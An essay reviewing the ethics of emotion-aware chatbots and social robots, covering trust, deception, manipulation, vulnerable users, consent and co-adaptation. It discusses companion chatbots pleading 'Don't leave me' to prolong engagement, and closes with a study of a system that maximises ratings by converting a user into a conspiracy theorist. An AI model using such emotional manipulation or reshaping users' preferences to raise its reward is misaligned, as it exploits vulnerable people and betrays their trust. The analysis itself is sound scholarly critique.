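# Ethical issues of affective computing in chatbots and social robots: trust, co-adaptation and vulnerable users

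## What affective computing is and how machines respond to emotion

Affective computing is the study and design of systems that detect, simulate or deliberately influence human emotion. Examples include a wristband that measures stress and a chatbot that answers a sad message with a gentle one. In *Affective Computing*, the engineer Rosalind Picard (1997) gave the field its standard definition: "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". This covers machines that recognise or express emotion, and even machines that might in some sense "have" it. Picard set aside how people feel about their computers and how those feelings change over time, which much of the later ethical argument is about.

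Affective computing met ridicule at first. In a 2010 memoir with the same main title as her book, *Affective Computing*, Picard recalled a reviewer who thought the first paper on the subject better suited to an in-flight magazine. The case for studying emotion came from engineering. Vision software could detect edges and movement but could not identify what mattered to a person, and neuroscientists were by then linking emotion to attention, memory and decision making. In *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, Tuschling and Weber-Guskar (2025) date the field's breakthrough to around 2010, when facial recognition improved and more wearable sensors came on the market. The field has since merged with machine learning. They also point out that worries about privacy and manipulation are as old as the field, since Picard's book has a chapter on them.

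Affective systems combine up to three technologies. Detection turns signals (a voice, a face, skin conductance, typed words) into an estimate of what someone feels. Dialogue reasoning uses that estimate to choose a response. Expression adds emotion to the response through wording, tone of voice, a face on a screen or a gesture. A response that sounds or looks like care for the user counts as simulated empathy, whether or not there is any feeling behind it.

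### One sentence through an older robot

When someone says "I'm fine, I suppose" in a flat voice to Pepper, a humanoid robot of the 2010s, several software modules divide the work. *NAOqi Audio*, part of the software's documentation, lists separate modules for recognizing speech, managing dialogue, detecting emotion in a voice, synthesizing speech and combining speech with gestures.

Microphones capture the sound, and the speech module turns it into text while the voice module scores the same sound without regard to the words. According to *ALVoiceEmotionAnalysis*, the voice module outputs levels for calm, anger, joy, sorrow and laughter, plus a level of excitement, after the utterance ends. It would probably score a flat "I'm fine, I suppose" as calm, perhaps with a little sorrow, but it could not identify resignation because it has no category for it.

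According to the robot's documentation, hosted by Maxtronics, a mood module then combines head angle, facial expression, smile, voice and the meaning of the words into a single rating of positive, negative or neutral. "Fine" suggests a positive mood but the voice may suggest a negative one, so the result could plausibly be neutral. Any doubt conveyed by "I suppose" has probably been lost by this point.

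The reply comes from a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. In an example from Maxtronics' *ALMood Tutorials*, the robot repeats "hey" for as long as the person looks it in the eyes, and stops when the person looks away. A rule based on mood instead of attention would work the same way, with "neutral" triggering a stock line. The synthetic voice speaks the line and the gesture module moves the arms.

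Pepper also displays a mood of its own. According to Maxtronics' *ALRobotMood*, the software computes the robot's "pleasure" from its surroundings and its battery, and a sufficient charge makes the value positive, so Pepper's apparent good mood partly reflects its battery level.

*A Multimodal Emotion Detection System during Human-Robot Interaction* describes another social robot with the same design as Pepper, in which one component analyses voices, another analyses faces, and both feed a dialogue system. An engineer can trace which label the software assigned and which rule it then applied, but an early labelling error carries through every later step. Tests of the systems are needed to show how often the labels are wrong.

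### The same sentence through a language model

A current chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text. It has no separate component that labels the user's emotion as "neutral", and no hand-written rule for responding to that label. If the user types the sentence instead of saying it, the flat voice is lost and "I suppose" is the only clue to how the user feels.

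A language model may pick up on distress that a user only hints at, because of its training text. In novels, letters and online forums, people who write "I'm fine, I suppose" often go on to admit that something is wrong, so a gentle question is a likely continuation. Developers then ask people which of several replies is better and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. If raters like warmth, the model becomes warmer, and where the raters are users, this can become a feedback loop. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) credits training on human ratings with making models better at inferring what a user intends.

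Tone also depends on persona instructions, the text that a company places ahead of the conversation. A model told to be a brisk office assistant might answer the sentence by offering to get on with the day's tasks, while the same model told to be an affectionate friend called Mia might write that it had been worried. Memory can also shape the reply. If stored notes mention a job interview the day before, the reply can include a question about how it went. When Kirk and colleagues wrote, most conversations still began with no memory of earlier ones. By July 2026, *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) treated personalisation and memory as ordinary features of chatbots.

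However, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that these may form because training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like traits, and machinery that emulates human psychology helps with that. Anthropic reports that when a user writes that everything is terrible, a representation labelled "loving" becomes active before the sympathetic reply and stays active during it. The researchers could also change the model's preferences by strengthening the representations of positive emotions. These representations can be measured, but the findings leave open whether the model feels anything.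 No engineer put the representations there on purpose, and it is harder to hold a company to account for them than for Pepper's list of rules.

### ELIZA

People confided in machines long before affective computing existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which many now call the first chatbot. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he intended it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines, not as a chatbot.

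*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the method in full. The program scans a typed sentence for keywords, some of which outrank others. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts and rules that reassemble them. One template looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", it isolates "hate", and the rule produces "What makes you think I hate you". Another rule turns any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", regardless of what BLAH means. If the program finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

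Once ELIZA has found a keyword, it discards everything after the next comma or full stop. Given "I'm fine, I suppose", it would drop "I suppose", the only part that hints at trouble, and could well reply "How long have you been fine?"

Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to talk by reflecting their words back. This role was practical because patients do not take a psychiatrist's simple questions as ignorance. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. Weizenbaum saw that this assumption comes from the speaker and sustains the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood". In his sample dialogue, the program simulates empathy with a template, printing that it is sorry to hear the user is depressed.

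In the famous story about ELIZA, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) traces the story to his own accounts of 1967 and 1976. Later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the sample dialogue, whose identity nobody has established. The project also found differing versions of that dialogue, with signs that someone tidied it before publication. The program's lines are better supported. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that when researchers recovered and ran the original code, its output followed the 1966 dialogue except in two places.

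The evidence for what people felt is an anecdote from the program's author, Weizenbaum, but he took it seriously. He wrote in 1976 that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's output is now called the "Eliza effect". Weizenbaum's position also cost him friends. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wanted to use such programs for therapy, a practice Weizenbaum called obscene. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied that computer therapy "would be moral if it would cure people". Weizenbaum held that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, and much of the present dispute is still about that disagreement.

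### Computers as social actors

The secretary knew that she was typing to a program. In the 1990s the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues studied this sort of behaviour in experiments, and their claim is known as "computers are social actors". In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people "mindlessly" apply social rules and expectations, including gender stereotypes, to computers. This differs from anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, intentions or character to something that is not human. For example, someone can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings.

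In a classic 1994 study, a computer presented students with facts about American culture, tested them and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Each student then rated the computer on the same machine, on an identical machine in another room or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine gave higher marks, about 5.6 compared with 4.5 on the other machine, much as people are kinder about a teacher when speaking to that teacher. The software never used the word "I". In this line of research, people were this polite to computers even while denying that computers deserved it.

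The original study had only ten students in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference, with a score of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty, but concedes that people today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a more recent study, makes a reasonable guess that the effect will hold for chatbots, because they are newer and provide stronger social cues than a desktop computer.

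Better evidence comes from studies that compare artificial partners with human ones. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 such studies and pooled the results of 146. People disclosed about as much to artificial partners as to human ones, and trusted them about as much when they performed equally well. But they were less generous towards artificial partners, showed them less moral concern and held them less responsible. The evidence on trust is stronger for behaviour than for self-reports, and most participants were young adults. The term "social actor" therefore seems only partly right, and the part that holds is worrying because people seem willing to confide in a partner that they hold less responsible than a human.

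People do not treat every device this way. Kirk and colleagues draw two conditions from the older theory. The technology must give social cues, such as greetings or facial expressions, and it must seem to be the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's. A phone fails the second condition even if its owner uses it for hours a day, but a chatbot with a name and a steady personality meets both.

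### Robots, companions and general chatbots

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gesture, expression or touch. A companion chatbot is a conversational program that a company offers mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) give Replika as an example in *Feeling Machines*. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, serves many tasks. The two kinds of chatbot differ more in marketing and persona than in technology, and their uses overlap because many people also talk to general chatbots about their personal problems.

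A body gives a robot more ways to sense emotion and respond to it. Its cameras and microphones can pick up cues that are missing from typed text, such as a slumped posture, and it can turn its head, hold someone's gaze or respond to a hand on its back. Its presence in the home also makes privacy a more pressing concern. People can become attached to a machine without a body, as ELIZA had already suggested, and a very human-looking body can backfire by producing the "uncanny valley" effect, the unease that people may feel at a machine that is almost but not quite human.

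### Three ethical questions and the evidence for them

The issue of trust is whether simulated care leads people to rely on a system more than they should, given how reliable it is and how well it serves their interests. Co-adaptation raises the question of how a person's habits, feelings and preferences change while a system keeps adjusting to that person. Vulnerability concerns which people are most open to harm and manipulation because of age, illness, isolation or current circumstances. Telling users they are talking to a machine does not settle any of these questions, since, as Chavan and colleagues note, fully aware users can still become deeply attached.

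Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. Philosophical argument can establish what would be wrong with a practice, but not how common it is. Tests of a system measure its output, not its effect on people. A laboratory experiment can show that a warm tone increases trust, usually over about half an hour, and Kirk and colleagues complain that much of what researchers know comes from single sessions. Randomised trials over several weeks can show cause and effect for longer, among people who agreed to take part. Field studies record real use in homes and care homes, often in small groups without a comparison group. Surveys and usage records show how widespread a behaviour is, but lonely people may seek out chatbots, so a link between loneliness and chatbot use does not show which came first. A case report can establish that something terrible happened, and sometimes what the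 chatbot's messages contained, but not how often such things happen or whether they would have happened anyway.

These differences can affect research findings. *The Relation between AI-Human Interaction and Human-Human Social Connectedness* (Wei, Xie and Cheung, 2026) reviewed 29 studies but could pool only eight. In experiments, talking to a language model was associated with feeling more connected to other people. Surveys taken at a single point in time showed no clear link for general chatbots.

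## Philosophical arguments about simulated emotion, manipulation and vulnerability

The oldest objection to machines that simulate emotion is that they deceive the people who use them, and its best-known version is about a robot dog. By 2002 about 90,000 people had bought Sony's AIBO, which had six programmed "emotions" and which promotional material described as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Some researchers hoped that robot pets would comfort lonely older people. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, called this goal misguided and unethical. The argument runs roughly as follows:

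1. Robot pets have no feelings. They only imitate animals that do.
2. To get from a robot what people get from a real pet, a person has to believe, at some level, that the robot returns their affection.
3. That belief is false, so the benefit depends on a delusion.
4. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and they breach it when a delusion leads them to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
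5. It is wrong to make a product with the intention of encouraging such a delusion, and it may be wrong even if the maker only foresees it.
6. Therefore it is wrong to make robot pets to serve as companions for lonely people.

Sparrow thinks that the duty to see the world accurately is weak, and that an owner who loves a robot dog is foolish rather than unethical. He blames the maker, but considers the robot dog AIBO harmless as a toy, like a television or a spinning top.

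Much depends on the claim that the relationship is worthless, which Sparrow supports by imagining bedridden grandparents whose family connects them to a virtual reality full of parties and skiing trips. The grandparents would be overjoyed, but few people would find this an acceptable way to treat them, even with their consent. The example is persuasive but much more extreme than a robot dog, because the grandparents lose their whole real lives, while someone with an AIBO can stroke it for an hour and then phone a friend. Some of the unease may come from that loss and not from the illusion.

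Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, still object that social robots deceive people, but their objection does not rely on a duty to see the world accurately. They focus on the person who ends up with a false belief rather than the person who caused it. On their account, a robot deceives anyone who comes to believe that it cares about them, even if nobody intended this. Their examples of unintended deception include the viceroy butterfly, whose markings make birds mistake it for an inedible species, and people with dementia who take a child's doll for a real baby and offer it their own bed.

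The Sharkeys argue that deception is wrong when it does harm. People who think a robot cares about them may confide in it or neglect other people, and those who think it understands the world may trust it with decisions beyond its ability, such as judging whether a child with scissors is doing crafts or about to poke them into a toaster.

The ethicists Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whom the Sharkeys are answering, hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. Under the Sharkeys' wider definition, a mirage can deceive as well as a doll, so calling something deceptive no longer implies that anyone is to blame. The Sharkeys partly address this problem by asking what makers should have foreseen, since a company that builds a robot companion for children can predict that some of them will think it is their friend. Their evidence of harm is also indirect. For babies,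 they rely on evidence from Romanian orphanages and from monkeys reared with wire or cloth "mothers", which shows the effects of having no carer rather than of having a robot as well as a carer.

Sparrow's and the Sharkeys' arguments lead to different conclusions about a woman with dementia who takes Paro, a furry robot seal, for a living pet, is calmer as a result and is not otherwise harmed. Giving her the robot would still be wrong under Sparrow's argument, but not under the Sharkeys'. This makes the Sharkeys' argument more plausible, but it also means that their case depends on evidence of harm, which philosophy cannot supply.

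### Users who know it is a machine

Most people who bought AIBO presumably knew that it was a gadget. Sparrow anticipated this reply. He concludes that owners who admit the dog is inanimate but sincerely love it as they would a real one must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. This inference is weak because it treats the emotion as proof of the belief. People cry over characters in novels without thinking that they exist. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (Rodogno, 2016) draws on philosophical work about such emotions to reject the charge that affection for a robot pet is sentimental. *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares these technologies to stage magic, where the performer and the audience create the illusion together. The Sharkeys accept the comparison for audiences who know something about robotics, but doubt that it holds for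 young children or people with cognitive impairments.

It may not hold for all other adults either. Shevlin, in *All too human?*, distinguishes "ironic" anthropomorphism, in which people play along as they would with a video game, from the sincere kind, in which they mean it literally. The two lie on a continuum, and Shevlin places many users' reports nearer the sincere end. After the companion app Replika suspended erotic role-play in early 2023, one user lamented that "the person I knew is gone". Such language is not decisive, since fans of a cancelled television series can sound similar. Stronger evidence comes from a survey that Shevlin cites, in which two-thirds of respondents agreed at least partly that ChatGPT was conscious. People can know that they are talking to a machine and still believe that it feels something.

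### Whether behaviour is enough

A more radical reply is that there is usually no deception. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher defends "ethical behaviourism", the view that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has, for ethical purposes, of what a robot feels. Danaher's partner cannot look into his mind to check that he loves her, so she goes by what he does, and he thinks the same standard should apply to robots. He also argues that facts about biology should not override the evidence of behaviour. If an apparently ordinary adult turned out to have no brain, it is hard to see why anyone should stop taking that person's feelings seriously.

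This is a claim about evidence and leaves open what feelings are. It also sets a fairly demanding test, because the behaviour must be complete and consistent. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, and a robot that signals affection while acting against its user's interests may be a false friend.

A current chatbot's affectionate sentences are weak evidence that it feels affection, because training on human writing and human ratings would probably lead a language model to produce them whether or not it felt any. A dog's whimper is good evidence of pain partly because the dog did not learn to whimper by studying records of animals in pain.

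Chatbots may also fail Danaher's own test of completeness. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy is valuable partly because it signals closeness and future commitment, and that it loses this function when it takes little effort or is automated. A friend who says "I'm here for you" may later drive to the hospital in the middle of the night, but a chatbot that says the same cannot, and its developer may soon replace it.

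Danaher criticizes robots that hide abilities much more harshly than robots that display feelings. In one of his examples, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. If the robot has become a companion, he calls this betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's idea that "thick" relationships, such as friendship, carry duties of loyalty that a market exchange does not. On this view, a companion robot owes loyalty to its user rather than its manufacturer.

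Danaher thinks that people who dismiss all robot friendship as fake cannot easily explain why this betrayal is so bad. That seems wrong, because the victim of a romance fraudster suffers something worse than theft even though the fraudster never loved them.

### Comfort against illusion

Someone could accept that users are under an illusion and still argue that their comfort is real. Cowie, in *Ethical issues in affective computing*, points out that making people feel better has direct moral value for utilitarians, and that critics who deny this from the outset will inevitably find mostly negatives. Sparrow objects that if happiness need not rest on an accurate view of the world, it would be simpler to give lonely older people antidepressants or opiates. That is a fair challenge to anyone who cares only about how people feel. It has less force against someone who counts comfort as one good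 among several, since opiates dull people, while a robot seal may leave them alert and talking to the nurses.

In practice, whether the comfort outweighs the illusion depends a lot on what the robot replaces. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, argue that economic pressure in aged care would turn even useful service robots into a means of reducing human contact. If a care home buys a robot seal and cuts an hour of staff time, the seal should be compared with the person it replaced. Comfort has a much better claim to outweigh illusion if the resident would otherwise have spent the evening alone.

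### One-sided bonds

In 2011 the roboticist Matthias Scheutz warned that people become attached to machines very easily, which is a danger even if nobody holds a false belief about the machine. The Sharkeys mention bomb disposal robots and robot vacuum cleaners, neither of which simulates emotion. Scheutz called these bonds unidirectional, because the person cares about the machine and the machine has nothing at stake. An attached person is likely to trust the machine, confide in it and follow its suggestions, so a company that controls the machine can use the bond to sell its products.

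One-sided love is not bad in itself. People love goldfish and dead grandparents, and get little or nothing back. The danger arises when a third party with its own interests decides what the loved object will say. Danaher illustrates this with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which Roxane falls in love with a handsome man whose letters another man has written. He suggests asking whose motives any robot's signals serve.

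Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, cite research linking impulse buying with "parasocial" relationships, the one-sided attachments people form to media figures. A companion has more power over its user than a television character has over a fan, because it can ask a particular person for something, which the character cannot do.

Scheutz suggested two remedies: a law requiring robots to keep reminding users that they are machines without emotions, and giving robots an emotional system or a sense of morality. The Sharkeys expect neither to work. They argue that reminders might not prevent attachment and could spoil the comfort that some patients get. When they wrote, attempts at machine morality had produced only narrow rules, such as when to remind a patient to take medicine. They prefer legislation against robot "friends" that use people's data to manipulate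 them. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which Scheutz co-wrote, is more balanced and looks for ways to rethink these relationships that keep the benefits of attachment while limiting the risks.

### For and against empathetic chatbots

Simulated empathy might do harm even when users understand and welcome it. Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue in *Computer says "No"* that chatbots should not try to regulate people's emotions, because painful emotions are useful. If a boss denies a woman a promotion because of her gender, anger makes her colleague aware of the injustice and gives them a motive to complain. A chatbot that soothes this anger is an "emotional pacifier". Pleasant emotions can also be mistaken, as when an uncle is proud of his nephew's maths results but the nephew cheated.

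A good friend considers whether an emotion fits the facts, rests on good reasons and is prudent. The friend also considers the person's character, and might encourage anger in someone who never stands up for themselves. Curry and Cercas Curry think that chatbots lack the understanding and values to make these judgements, and that nobody can hold a chatbot accountable when it gets them wrong.

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues ask whether a machine's expressions of empathy help the person who receives them, setting aside whether the machine can really empathise. Humans tire of empathising and favour their own group, while ChatGPT did neither in their informal tests. They also cite a study in which health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions above physicians' for both quality and bedside manner. Their co-author Paul Bloom, a psychologist,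 wrote a well-known attack on human empathy as irrational and prejudiced, which Curry and Cercas Curry use in their own argument. Inzlicht (2024) later explained in *The Anti-Anti Approach* that the paper was less about supporting AI than about answering critics.

The evidence in the paper is thin. The raters were onlookers, not the patients, as Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge, and a few conversations cannot show that a model is impartial. They also qualify their praise. They call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy empathic AI without telling people what it is, and they accept that it could incline people to put its makers' interests first and that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour.

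The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Curry and Cercas Curry allow that validating emotions may be useful in psychotherapy and education, and Inzlicht and colleagues hold that constructive empathy requires "moral discernment", which they are not sure AI can manage. They differ mainly over how likely a chatbot is to tell justified from unjustified anger. Models have improved greatly since 2022 and can discuss in detail whether a complaint is fair, but even a more intelligent chatbot will usually hear only one side of a quarrel.

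Even with better judgement, empathic AI could still affect how people treat one another. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that a constantly available, unconditionally compassionate listener will stop people from seeking empathy from one another and from giving it.

### What counts as manipulation

When a user types "goodnight", a companion chatbot might reply "Don't leave me". Researchers have recorded farewells of this kind in commercial apps. Whether such a reply is manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation.

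Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision making. The user can see Mia's plea but not the reason for it, which may be that such lines make conversations longer. Whether the plea counts as manipulation depends on whether a hidden purpose is enough or the words themselves must be hidden. The definition also seems to imply that a company could stop manipulating people by announcing that its companions beg in order to keep users online.

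The philosopher Robert Noggle sees manipulation as closer to trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers inappropriate. "Don't leave me" invites guilt, which would be appropriate only if leaving hurt someone. A designer who writes the line while thinking that Mia feels nothing is trying to produce misplaced guilt. This account explains why the same words from a frightened child are not manipulative. It works less well when no such designer wrote the line. A language model may have picked it up from romantic fiction or from training on users' ratings.

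Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. Mia's reply fits this account because it makes leaving slightly uncomfortable. But so does a friend's "oh, stay a bit longer", so defenders of the account have to say how much pressure is too much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Mia's reply seems to meet this definition because it gives no reason to stay, but a smile seems to meet it for the same reason.

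Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, argues that manipulators are careless. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons for acting. By this standard, Mia's line is manipulative if it remains in use because it keeps people online and nobody has checked whether staying is good for them.

All these accounts describe influence that in some way bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Klenk's seems the most useful for chatbots because it does not require anyone to intend to manipulate, and a company cannot avoid the charge of manipulation by posting a disclosure notice. Its weakness is that a developer's indifference can be hard to prove.

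### Nudges and good purposes

Richard Thaler and Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or altering incentives much. A message such as "You have been talking for two hours. Would you like to stop for tonight?" is a nudge. "Don't leave me" may be one too, since the user can still close the app without paying a fee. An influence can be both a nudge and manipulation, because nudges are defined by what they leave unchanged and manipulation by how it works. Some designs go beyond nudging, such as Berzuk and colleagues' example of a robot that can hand someone an object but has no physical means of taking it back.

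One test of an acceptable nudge is whether it would still work if explained honestly. The two-hour reminder would work just as well if the company added that people tend to lose track of time, but Mia's plea would lose much of its effect if the next line explained that it makes users stay longer. The test is imperfect because some attached users would stay anyway. Researchers have measured how far robots can nudge people in laboratory experiments, but the results cannot determine which nudges are acceptable.

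A good purpose can sometimes excuse manipulation. Suppose that Mia's user is suicidal and the plea keeps him online until a counsellor joins. Danaher describes Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell's view that a robot may deceive when this serves a greater good, and notes that most people admire those who lied to the Nazis about the Jews in their basement. The same reasoning could justify Mia's plea, although it would still be manipulative because it would keep the user online through misplaced guilt. It would not be justified if honesty would have worked, and here the chatbot could tell him that a counsellor will join in two minutes and ask him to wait.

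According to the Sharkeys, Sorell and Draper condemn robotic deception only when the deceiver wants to get something out of the deceived person. This standard is too lenient, since a company may profit from longer conversations while sincerely believing that they relieve loneliness.

### Who is vulnerable

A UK research council's principles for robotics, which Cowie discusses, oppose using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. That wording does not specify who those users are. The usual answer is a list of groups, and the Sharkeys mention babies, young children and vulnerable older people. Lists are easy to apply because a regulator can check a date of birth. But a list that included everyone over 75 would cover a retired robotics professor and miss a 40-year-old man whose wife died last month.

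Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, groups children, grieving people and isolated people by their susceptibility, not their identity, because they are all more likely to form intense attachments, disclose intimate information or rely too much on a companion. The bioethicist Florencia Luna has similarly argued that vulnerability should be understood as layers instead of labels. For example, a widower's grief is one layer and his sleeplessness another, and both may be gone in a year.

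Affective computing makes these temporary conditions easier to exploit. An ordinary advertiser may never learn that the man's wife has died, but a companion he talks to at night could learn it almost immediately. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar point out that people are easier to manipulate when others have access to their emotional states, including states they have not noticed themselves. Uğuz adds that companions depend commercially on engagement, so the least resilient users may be the most profitable. She compares this to indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than others, though she concedes that the label is debatable. Her argument assumes that more use brings in more money. Under a flat subscription, heavy users cost more to serve, although dependent users are probably less likely to cancel.

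If vulnerability is treated as a condition, a system has to detect that the widower is grieving in order to protect him, and that requires the same monitoring that would make it easy to exploit him. One way to avoid this is to give everyone the protection they would need when they are most vulnerable, at least where doing so takes little away from other people. For example, hardly anyone would lose much if Mia stopped begging. Where a restriction would take away something that many users value, a crude rule such as an age limit may be less intrusive than constant emotional surveillance.

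### The paternalism objection

Protecting people from their own choices means somebody else decides what is good for them. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict an adult's liberty to prevent harm to others, but not for the adult's own good. If Mia consoles the widower, he could reasonably tell Sparrow that his sentimentality is his own business. Cowie similarly argues that people may live by the "puritan" principle that technology should not exist merely to make people feel better, but may not impose it on others. Calling people vulnerable can also be condescending. Field researchers have recorded older people's own opinions about robots and deception.

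Mill made an exception for children, and he thought it acceptable to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if the man did not know of the danger. Philosophers now call interference with choices that are not fully informed or voluntary "soft" paternalism. If Mia's plea works by making the widower feel misplaced guilt, a rule against it protects his decision to go to bed. The rule limits what the company may do to him and leaves him free to have a companion.

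The Sharkeys' main proposal goes further. It would treat robots somewhat like medicines, prohibiting sensitive uses by default until manufacturers produce convincing evidence of benefit. This seems right for robots that look after babies. But depending on who counts as vulnerable, the rule might also cover a lucid 85-year-old woman who wants a robot cat. It would then override a choice that harms nobody else, and she would be worse off while waiting for the evidence.

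### Consent

The usual alternative to paternalism is informed consent, which means giving people the facts and letting them choose. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that this works for social robots. Users may not know what a robot can do. For example, a robot that closes its eyes may still be watching through another camera. Better disclosure would help with that, but it would help less with automatic responses. Infants follow a robot's gaze, and adults attribute agency to moving shapes and even to a moving stick, so someone can fully understand a warning and still become attached.

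Berzuk and colleagues suggest that some users may be unable to make a meaningful decision however well informed they are. This goes too far as a general claim, because an automatic feeling need not lead to an automatic action. People buy tickets to films they know will make them cry. Berzuk and colleagues also concede that many demonstrations of robots manipulating people are scripted and rely on abilities that are not feasible in real settings.

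A more serious problem is that new users agree to the terms before they have formed any attachment, so they cannot know what leaving will feel like in six months. By then, they can withdraw consent only by giving up a companion they have come to love, and the system has helped to create that attachment. Doctors who prescribe addictive painkillers face a similar problem, so they warn patients in advance, limit the dose and review the prescription. Users would likewise need to renew their consent to a companion, preferably through a process separate from the companion itself.

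Children cannot give informed consent, so in research a parent normally gives permission and the child gives "assent", a simpler expression of willingness. Berzuk and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than he did in class, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. The experimenters also noted a risk of "permanent attachment" and of a preference for robots over people.

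A single short session cannot show a lasting benefit. A child's parents could weigh the possible gain against the risk, but the child would be the one to form any attachment. The child's willingness to play would also be weak evidence of agreement, because an engaging robot makes children want to play. Children tell robots secrets that they would keep from adults, and a parent's permission to play does not obviously entitle the manufacturer to hear those secrets.

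The ability of people with dementia to consent can vary between decisions and from day to day. A man may understand in the morning that Paro the seal is a robot and believe by evening that it is alive. According to Quartz's *Robots could save the world from its aging problem*, health care providers say they introduce the seal factually, though some do so more clearly than others. These introductions are honest, but a person who forgets them will not have a lasting understanding of what Paro is.

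When a person with dementia can no longer decide for himself, other people have to decide for him, and philosophers disagree about how. Ronald Dworkin argued that the values the person held while competent should take priority. Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should attend to the interests he has now. The two views conflict if, for example, a retired engineer who always despised sentimental gadgets now strokes a robot seal contentedly. Dresser's view seems the better guide here, because the seal is a mild intervention and staff can take it away at any time. If he pushes it away, they should treat that as a refusal. If he starts giving up his bed for it, as some people with dementia have done for dolls, his contentment is no longer enough to justify leaving it with him.

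## Theories of how people and machines adapt to each other

A companion chatbot helps to shape what its users want, which is partly why a new user cannot know what they will want from it in six months. The French computer scientist Laurence Devillers, who works on robots that recognise emotion, treats this co-adaptation of person and machine as a central ethical problem of affective computing. She asks how people will adapt to the machines that engineers are working hard to adapt to them.

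Devillers links co-adaptation to nudging and manipulation, and to their effects on people's decisions, perception, attention and memory. Some co-adaptation is harmless. For example, an older man may speak more slowly to a robot that speaks slowly to him, and this may make their interaction go better. The effects she raises are still worth studying because nobody designs how the person adapts. She has called for long-term studies by computer scientists, doctors and psychologists, but so far there is more theory than data.

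Machines adapt to people at several speeds. A system adjusts its replies and stored memories to one person, while retraining on users' reactions, which may take months, changes the model for everyone.

### A moving target

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. The usual method assumes that a user's preferences are stable and form outside the interaction. The developer uses people's ratings to estimate how much a user values each action, then trains the system to choose actions with high estimated value.

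Kirk and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when someone feels they are in a relationship with the system. They use "socioaffective alignment" for the task of aligning a system with human goals while accounting for the influence that user and system have on each other. In simple notation, let θₜ stand for the user's state of mind at time t, including preferences, beliefs and mood. The value of an action is then R(aₜ, θₜ), and the state of mind changes according to

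θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ).

The user's state tomorrow depends on their state today and on what the system does today, so the system's actions help set the standard by which the user will judge it.

This notation is simplified from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates the problem with a man called Bob. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would score the first one he sees at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it has at least three rounds, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than zero.

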